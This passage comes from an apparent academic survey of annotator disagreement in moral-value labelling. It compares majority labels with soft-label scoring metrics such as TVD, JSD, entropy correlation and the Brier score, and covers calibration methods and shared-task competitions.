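Some of the main value corpora are hard to classify as either descriptive or prescriptive. Hoover and colleagues, for example, gave the Twitter annotators a coding guide but encouraged them to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues warn that mixing the two approaches neither captures a clear range of views nor applies one standard consistently.

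### The majority as a working reference

The most practical objection is that users need a single answer, but having to choose one label doesn't show that the rejected readings are mistaken. A social media company has to remove a post or leave it up, and Röttger and colleagues accept that it may need a classifier that applies one policy consistently. Fleisig and colleagues add that most models give only one output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it except by comparing it with an aggregated label.

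Social scientists often need to know how frequently readers see a value in a set of texts, rather than a decision about each text. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 posts, 30 percent of readers would see loyalty in it. With very large panels, the majority label would be "absent" for every post, but readers would see loyalty in an average of 300 posts each. A researcher who reported that loyalty was missing from these posts would misrepresent how people read them.

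A majority label can still be a useful reference point if researchers do not treat it as the truth about the text. Chetvergov and colleagues use it this way in *STONIC*. Three annotators each labelled the same 200 free-text answers from language models to questions about difficult situations. For each of Schwartz's ten basic values, they marked whether the answer supported it, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction or did not contain it ("absent"). A value counted as present if at least two annotators chose anything except "absent", even if one thought the answer supported the value and the other thought it opposed it.

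Fleiss' kappa for presence was 0.415, and raw agreement was 73.8 percent. If the agreement figure is an average over pairs of annotators, one of the three annotators disagreed with the majority label on about 39 percent of the 2,000 decisions, or nearly 800. Chetvergov and colleagues call the majority label a "task-local reference" rather than a universal ground truth.

They also say that moderate agreement justifies using the majority as this reference. A kappa isn't enough to justify this, and the better justification is that their claims are modest. They use the reference to compare programs that detect values, and report that one called FULCRA matched the majority most closely, with an F1 of 0.806. This result describes agreement with three particular annotators, so it holds even if some of their majority labels are mistaken. The comparison has another weakness, however, because FULCRA's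 score covers only 91 of the answers, while the other programs' scores cover all 200.

### Two lone labels for loyalty

Ana can support her loyalty label by pointing to the subsidies, which the factory post didn't need to mention if its only complaint was about lost jobs. Taking the town's money and then leaving could betray people who had helped. The same detail supports Ben's label, fairness, since the owner kept a benefit without giving the town what it had paid for. Leaving loyalty blank therefore doesn't mean Ben missed the significance of the subsidies. Ana's label is a defensible reading of the text and, if she is sincere, an accurate report of what she saw. It would be an error only if a guideline excluded this kind of obligation.

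Suppose a shop posts, "Double points on your loyalty card this weekend", and one annotator in three marks loyalty. The annotator has a reason, since the word appears in the post, but Moral Foundations Theory defines loyalty as standing by one's group, and the post does not appeal to that. Regular customers could loosely be said to stand by a shop, but this shop is offering them points to return, and that offer works just as well on people who feel no loyalty to it.

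The annotator may value loyalty above everything, but that doesn't affect what the post expresses. In a prescriptive project, the label is an error because it conflicts with the definition. In a descriptive project, the annotator's answer may be sincere, but a researcher would have to ask whether they saw an appeal to loyalty or only recognised the word. If they only recognised the word, they answered a different question from the one they were asked.

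Both labels have one vote out of three, so a vote count does not distinguish them. If a second annotator had also responded to the word on the card, loyalty would have become the majority label, and only the annotator who left it blank would have been right.

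## Ways of scoring that keep minority labels

When researchers can't tell whether a label chosen by only one annotator is right, they can score a classifier against the individual labels instead of taking a majority vote first. Several scores do this, but each has a weakness that can let a poor classifier score well. When only a few annotators label each item, some still discourage predicting minority labels.

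### Matching the share of votes

A classifier can give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a researcher can compare that probability with the soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked the value. For example, if one of three annotators marks loyalty, the soft label is 1/3, and the ideal prediction is also 1/3.

The simplest comparison is total variation distance (TVD), which Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed for tasks like this. If p is the classifier's probability for each answer and q is the share of annotators who gave it, then

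TVD = ½ Σ |p − q|

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With only "present" and "absent" to choose from, TVD is just the gap between the two figures for "present".

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far p and q each lie from their average, m:

JSD = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where KL(p, m) = Σ p log₂(p / m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when p gives a high probability to an answer that has a low probability under m. If the classifier predicts 0 for loyalty, the average probability of "present" is 1/6, the two KL terms are 0.26 and 0.12, and their average, the JSD, is 0.19.

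Other measures use entropy to compare only the amount of uncertainty. Entropy is scaled here so that an evenly split yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1. A soft label of 1/3 has an entropy of 0.92.

| Prediction for loyalty | TVD | JSD | Difference in entropy | Rounded answer under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.92 | Correct |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 | Wrong |
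| 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The majority rule gives a classifier the same score for predicting 1/3 as for predicting 0, while every other column scores the two differently. TVD treats 0 and 2/3 as equally bad, but JSD penalizes 0 more because that prediction is certain about a label on which the panel disagreed. Entropy is the same for 1/3 and 2/3, so a classifier that predicts 2/3 matches the panel's uncertainty exactly even though it has swapped the majority and the minority.

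Entropy correlation applies the same idea to a whole set of texts. The researcher calculates the entropy of the annotators' answers and of the classifier's predictions for each text, then correlates the two. A high correlation means that the classifier's predictions tend to be more uncertain for texts on which annotators disagree more. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* traces the measure to work by Alexandra Uma and others in 2020.

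### Soft-label training on moral value data

Falk and Lapesa used all three measures to compare RoBERTa trained on majority labels with RoBERTa trained on soft labels. The first figure in each cell is for the model trained on majority labels, and the second is for the model trained on soft labels.

| Corpus | Entropy correlation (higher is better) | TVD (lower is better) | JSD (lower is better) |
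|---|---|---|---|
| ValueEval | 0.155 → 0.253 | 0.134 → 0.122 | 0.165 → 0.142 |
| Reddit | 0.291 → 0.407 | 0.113 → 0.103 | 0.122 → 0.124 |
| Twitter | 0.505 → 0.535 | 0.119 → 0.117 | 0.139 → 0.153 |

Soft labels clearly helped the model predict which ValueEval arguments and Reddit comments people disagree about. The gain on Twitter was small, about the size of the variation between training runs. The version trained on majority labels was also a strong baseline, because its probabilities were averaged over five separately trained copies, and averaging already makes predictions less extreme.

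On Twitter, JSD got worse while the other two measures improved, probably because Falk and Lapesa took the square root of JSD, as some common software does. The published figures suggest this, because most of the JSDs are larger than the TVDs beside them, which the formula above does not allow. The square root magnifies small errors. If nobody marks a value and a model gives it a probability of 5 percent, TVD is 0.05 but the square root of JSD is 0.16. A model that is never quite certain therefore does much worse on this version of JSD than on TVD.

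On texts with a lot of disagreement, models trained on vote shares came closer to the annotators in all three corpora, but their predictions stayed uncertain on Reddit comments about which people agreed. Falk and Lapesa describe this as a shift from overconfidence to excessive uncertainty, which does seem to be a side effect of training on such soft labels.

Keeping every label in the training data was not enough by itself. Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5 with each annotator's label as a separate example, and its entropy correlation on Twitter was 0.003, compared with 0.478 for the version trained to predict vote counts. On Reddit, the vote-count version's entropy correlation was 0.202, even though its average difference in entropy from the annotators was only 0.002. Its predictions were too certain for some comments and too uncertain for others, and these errors cancelled out in the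 average.

### Scoring well by hedging

A low distance can also come from the rarity of the values. If a program gives every value a probability of zero, its TVD on each text equals the share of annotators who marked the value. By Ren and colleagues' counts, annotators marked each foundation in about 15 percent of the Twitter annotations on average, so this program would have a TVD of about 0.15 on the five foundations. RoBERTa's 0.117 is better, though by less than it first appears. (Falk and Lapesa's average also includes the more common "non-moral" label, which would raise the program's figure.)

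Another easy method is to make every prediction less certain. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence makes the second true, false or neither. Some models learned from the 100-person soft labels. Others learned from majority labels after "label smoothing", which takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority answer and spreads it equally over all the answers, whether or not anybody disagreed.

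Smoothing uses no information about disagreement, but it still reduced the average KL divergence from 0.226 to as little as 0.175. Real soft labels reduced it further, to 0.136. Entropy correlation separated the methods much more clearly. It was 0.487 for plain majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 for every amount of smoothing, and 0.643 for soft labels. The model with the heaviest smoothing did better than the soft-label model on the third of the items that annotators disagreed on most, but its error was more than twice as large on the third they agreed on most.

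*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes an extreme version of the same problem. If a model predicts about 0.5 for everything, the distance between its predictions and the vote shares is small on contested items, because the vote shares there are also near 0.5. The paper therefore reports distances alongside measures of whether the model can tell contested items from clear ones and whether its probabilities match the votes on clear items, both of which a model that always predicts 0.5 fails.

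### What three votes can measure

All these measures treat the soft label as the target, but most value datasets have only three or four votes per text. With three votes, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 30 percent of people would mark a value, the share in a random panel of three has a standard error of 0.26. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 84 votes. A classifier that correctly predicted 30 percent would still have an average TVD of 0.21 against panels of three.

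Total variation distance (TVD) can give a classifier a worse score for predicting the true proportion of people who hold a view. Suppose that 10 percent of people would see loyalty in each of many texts, and that three randomly chosen people label each text. A classifier that always predicts 0.10 has an average TVD of 0.146, while one that always predicts 0 has an average of 0.100, because most panels contain nobody who sees loyalty. The same holds for any reading shared by fewer than about one person in five. With small panels, a classifier can therefore lower its TVD by ignoring small minorities, which is the fault that soft labels were supposed to correct.

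Baan and colleagues say one advantage of TVD is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a classifier scores best by reporting the true probabilities. This is correct if the share of people who choose each label is known exactly. They tested the measure on data with 100 votes per item and warn that it needs a reliable estimate of how people answer.

Squaring the errors solves this problem. In the same example, the average squared error is 0.030 for a prediction of 0.10 and 0.040 for a prediction of 0. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both kinds of error and calls the squared version the soft Brier score. Squared error is the safer choice for panels of three or four, although noise in the votes still keeps it well above zero.

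Entropy correlation needs the most annotators. Kohli trained models on soft labels from random subsets of the 100 annotators and measured how much of the full set's improvement over majority labels remained.

| Annotators per item in training | Share of the gain in KL divergence | Share of the gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

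A few votes are usually enough to show which answer is most common and roughly how common it is, and KL divergence depends mostly on that. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers, which small panels often miss. Kohli found a similar pattern in safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where three annotators gave 90 percent of the improvement in KL divergence but 62 percent of the improvement in entropy correlation.

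The test items in these experiments always had the full set of votes. Value datasets have small panels in their test data too, which limits the score any model can get. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, so a model that predicted the 100-vote entropies perfectly would score only 0.44 against panels of three. Falk and Lapesa used different texts and a different type of correlation, so this limit doesn't apply exactly to their results, but their correlations of 0.25 or 0.40 may be much better than they look.

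The TVD between two sets of human labels helps to show what score is realistic for a model. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a TVD of 0.45 between one set of human labels and another, where the maximum is 1. The TVD from human labels was 0.49 for a group of language models and 0.75 for a randomised model.

### Accepting any label that someone gave

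A more lenient approach is to accept a label if at least one annotator supports it. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, measured this support for 1,000 short Russian texts. Two language models chose one of Schwartz's ten basic values for each text, and the researchers kept only texts on which the models agreed. Two annotators from a pool of 12 then independently chose the most prominent value in each text. At least one annotator chose the same value as the models in 95.0 percent of the texts, and both did in 61.1 percent.

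The difference between these figures comes from 339 texts on which exactly one of the two people backed the reference value. A strict rule would reject those labels, but an any-support rule accepts them. Neither person backed the reference value in the remaining 50 texts.

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the number of annotators. Each annotator chose the reference value in 78 percent of texts. Two independent annotators with that rate would give the reference value at least one vote in 95 percent of texts and two votes in 61 percent, almost exactly as observed. Three would give it at least one vote in 99 percent, even if their labels were no better.

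Chetvergov and colleagues used the human choices to check the reference values, but they scored language models against the reference value alone. The 20 models in their main analysis matched it in 68.3 percent of all the texts and in 69.1 percent of those where at least one of the two people backed it. These averages imply that the models also matched it in about half of the 50 texts where neither person backed it. The models may have been right about some of these texts, but other language models had set the reference values, so both sets of models may share readings that people don't.

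Scoring classifiers by any-support also requires a penalty for labels that nobody gave. In the post about the factory owner, Ana and Ben marked fairness and Ana alone marked loyalty. A classifier that marks all five foundations finds both labels, so it gets full marks if the score only measures how many of the annotators' labels it found. But it also marks care, authority and purity, which no annotator marked. Only two of its five labels have support, so its precision is 0.40.

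A researcher can also compute F1 using recall from the majority labels and precision from all the labels that anyone gave. A classifier is then penalized for missing a majority label or marking a label that no annotator gave, but not for marking or omitting a minority label. In the earlier example of 100 texts, Model A marked 14 of the 20 texts that had a single vote, and Model B marked 2. Under this rule, Model A scores 0.93 and Model B 0.90, a much smaller difference than under either the majority rule or the any-annotator rule. The rule is still too generous in one respect, because a classifier isn't penalized for a wrong label if even one annotator made the same mistake.

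Partial credit reduces that problem. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection with three to six annotators per item, splits each answer between right and wrong. If the soft label is 1/3 and the classifier marks the value, the answer counts as a third of a true positive and two thirds of a false positive. If the classifier leaves the value out, the answer counts as a third of a false negative. With this method, Models A and B have nearly equal F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.71.

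The study, however, adjusts the raw vote shares. If k of N annotators say yes, the soft label is (k + 1) / (N + 2), which avoids complete certainty after only a few votes. One yes out of three becomes 0.40, and no yes out of three becomes 0.20. With these soft labels, Model A leads Model B by 0.56 to 0.49. The adjustment assumes that a value is as likely to be present as absent before anyone has voted, which is wrong for a value as rare as purity. It adds the equivalent of 12 positive texts among the 60 that nobody marked. Researchers who use this score for moral values should start from each value's actual prevalence instead.

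Some scores give partial credit for similar labels. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of similarities between labels, so a classifier is penalised less for choosing a label close in meaning to the gold label. Many errors on Schwartz's values are of this kind. In the Russian texts, about half of the models' wrong answers were neighbours of the reference value on Schwartz's circle, compared with a quarter expected by chance.

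But a minority label can be very different from the majority label. The two readers of the multi-party argument chose values on opposite sides of the circle, so a classifier that matched one reader's answer would get little credit for similarity to the other's. Partial credit can also make a systematic error look mild. The models in the Russian study mislabeled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but made the reverse error only 2.9 percent of the time. A researcher who used these models to compare how often the two values appear would undercount universalism, however similar the labels are.

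### Predicting which texts will split a panel

Some users only need to know where people are likely to disagree. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that when disagreement is predicted for a text, a research team could collect extra labels for it, and the moderator of a public discussion could ask participants what they meant.

They compared two ways of predicting annotator disagreement, using ValueEval arguments. The direct method trains a classifier on whether the annotators disagreed about a value. The inferred method first predicts each annotator's label, then flags the argument if the predicted labels differ. To keep the experiment manageable, they used eight of the 20 value categories and the four annotators, out of 39, who had labelled the most arguments in common.

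| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, a separate BERT for each annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Inferred, one BERT with a separate output for each annotator | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Inferred, one Llama told who the annotator is | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Direct, BERT | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct, Llama | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

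The direct method was far better, and the inferred one did worse than random guessing. Rounding may explain part of this failure. Suppose a model gives each of four annotators a 40 percent chance of marking achievement. Each prediction is rounded to "absent", so the model predicts agreement. But if the four decide independently, the chance that they disagree is 84 percent. Combining the probabilities before rounding might have given a much better result.

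The F1 scores understate how useful the direct method is. Random guessing has a precision of 0.53, which implies that about 53 percent of the test cases were split items. A program that flagged every case would then have an F1 of about 0.69, almost the same as BERT's 0.70. BERT is still more useful, because 85 percent of its flags were correct. A research team that can relabel only some of its texts should therefore look at precision when the method flags that many texts.

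The two methods may also have been tested on different data. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases of the rarer class, which they could not do for the inferred method. If they also balanced the test data, some of the difference in F1 comes from how common split items were in each test set.

Whether an item is split also depends on the size of the panel. If 10 percent of people would mark a value in a text, four annotators disagree about it 34 percent of the time and six disagree 47 percent of the time. Annotator mistakes also create split items. A text flagged as split therefore probably needs another look, but the researcher still has to find out whether it supports more than one reading.

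### Calibration for groups with different values

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are true, so that values it rates at 70 percent are present about 70 percent of the time. Researchers usually check this against the majority label. Baan and colleagues showed why that check fails when people disagree. They imagined a perfect classifier that reports the exact share of votes for every answer, giving a probability of 0.62 to an answer that 62 of 100 people choose. The usual measure counts the majority answer as correct, so this classifier scores as underconfident. In their test, the perfect classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary RoBERTa.

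Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, check calibration separately for groups of annotations. Their method, MC-STL, groups the annotations by the reasons that accompany them, by a list of values such as Schwartz's, or by the annotators' social background. The model learns a set of numbers for each group and adds them to its numerical representation of the text before predicting a label. Training penalises both wrong predictions and any gap between the average prediction for a group and that group's labels. Groups that differ most from the whole dataset count more in the second penalty.

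To measure calibration, Parappan and Henao divide each group's predictions into ten bins and fit a line to the actual rates, with a slope of 1 being ideal. They also calculate a minority score, which for yes-or-no labels is the average probability the model gives to labels outside the majority. Each cell of the table lists MC-STL first, then a model without groups, then a model trained only on majority labels.

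| Dataset | Groups based on | Calibration slope | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | Reasons | 0.99 / 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.51 / 0.37 |
| ValuePrism, Schwartz labels | List of values | 0.98 / 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.50 / 0.49 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | Background | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.34 / 0.22 |
| D3CODE, offensiveness | Background | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.31 / 0.15 |

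Training only on majority labels gave the worst slope and the lowest minority score on all four datasets. MC-STL had the best slope on each, but on D3CODE its minority score was lower than the score of the model without groups. Parappan and Henao suggest that age, gender and region describe the D3CODE annotators too roughly, so the method averages over people who behave very differently. Always predicting 0.5 would have given a minority score of 0.50 on D3CODE, better than all three models.

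The ValuePrism results are weaker evidence about human minorities than they seem. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, the source of the dataset, Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate both the judgements and the reasons for them, so the groups do not consist of people who disagree. The model also receives the group of each judgement it has to predict. When groups are based on reasons, a researcher can assign a new judgement to a group only after seeing its reason, and a reason about protecting life already reveals a lot about whether somebody supports an action. The DICES result is the most convincing of the four because a person's background is available in advance.

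A model could be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between texts, by giving every text the average rate for its group. Parappan and Henao therefore also report how well each model separates the two answers, where 0.5 is chance. MC-STL scored highest on all four datasets, with 0.76 on the ValuePrism duties and 0.63 on D3CODE, compared with 0.71 and 0.61 for the model without groups. Nobody appears to have applied the method to labels for the values expressed in a text.

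### Competitions that score disagreement

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people's labels vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions of each item's soft label, each annotator's own label, or both.

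The organisers replaced cross-entropy, the soft-label score from earlier editions, because it can behave counterintuitively. If the soft label is 1/3, for example, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.92 instead of 0, and a prediction of exactly 0 has an infinite cross-entropy. For irony they used Manhattan distance, which is twice the TVD when there are two possible answers. For ratings on a scale they used Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 instead of 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1.

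Opt-ICL, a language model given examples of each annotator's earlier labels, ranked first overall in both tasks. Its Manhattan distance for irony was 0.422 (a TVD of 0.21), compared with 0.518 (a TVD of 0.26) for a baseline that gave every item the same answer. Each item had only about five annotators, so if 30 percent of people see irony in a text, even a classifier that predicted exactly 30 percent would have an average TVD of 0.17. Opt-ICL may therefore have had less room for improvement than its score suggests.

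The three best systems predicted individual annotators' labels and built the soft labels from them. This is close to the inferred method that failed for Homayounirad and colleagues, so the approach can work with other models and data. But every annotator in the LeWiDi test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues note.

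LeWiDi doesn't seem to have held a fourth edition in 2026. The NLPerspectives workshop, which hosted the 2025 competition, does not list one in its 2026 programme. The largest recent competition of this kind is EXIST 2026, on sexism in memes and TikTok videos. Its 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, of which 523 gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. EXIST ranked the two kinds separately. For yes-or-no predictions, it dropped items on which no answer had enough votes. For the type of sexism in a meme, two votes were enough. None of these competitions covered moral values.

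### Matching the score to the purpose

How many labels a project needs depends on what it measures. Three votes are too few to estimate the share of readers who see loyalty in one post. But if 30 percent of readers would see it in each of 1,000 posts, three votes per post are enough to estimate the overall share with a standard error of less than one percentage point. This assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the readers. A small team of students can't provide such an estimate, however many posts they label, because their shared habits don't average out.

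A classifier could get the overall share right by giving every post the same probability, so researchers comparing topics or periods should check the share within each one. Predicting one person's reading requires many labels from that person and a per-annotator score. A screening tool requires panels of a consistent size.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Annotation data required |
|---|---|---|
| One public label for each text | F1 against the majority label or a written standard, reported separately for unanimous and split items | At least three independent annotators per text, clear guidelines, and a record of each person's labels |
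| An estimate of how a population reads a set of texts | Error in the average share for each topic or period, plus the soft Brier score | A representative sample of readers; a few votes on each of many texts, or dozens per text to estimate shares for single texts |
| A prediction of one person's reading | Per-annotator and worst-off scores, compared with a model that does not know who the annotator is | Dozens of labels or more from each person, with some texts held back for testing |
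| A screening tool for texts that need another look | Precision and recall for split items at the number of texts the team can review, compared with flagging everything | The same number of independent annotators for every text, and repeat labels for some texts to identify slips |
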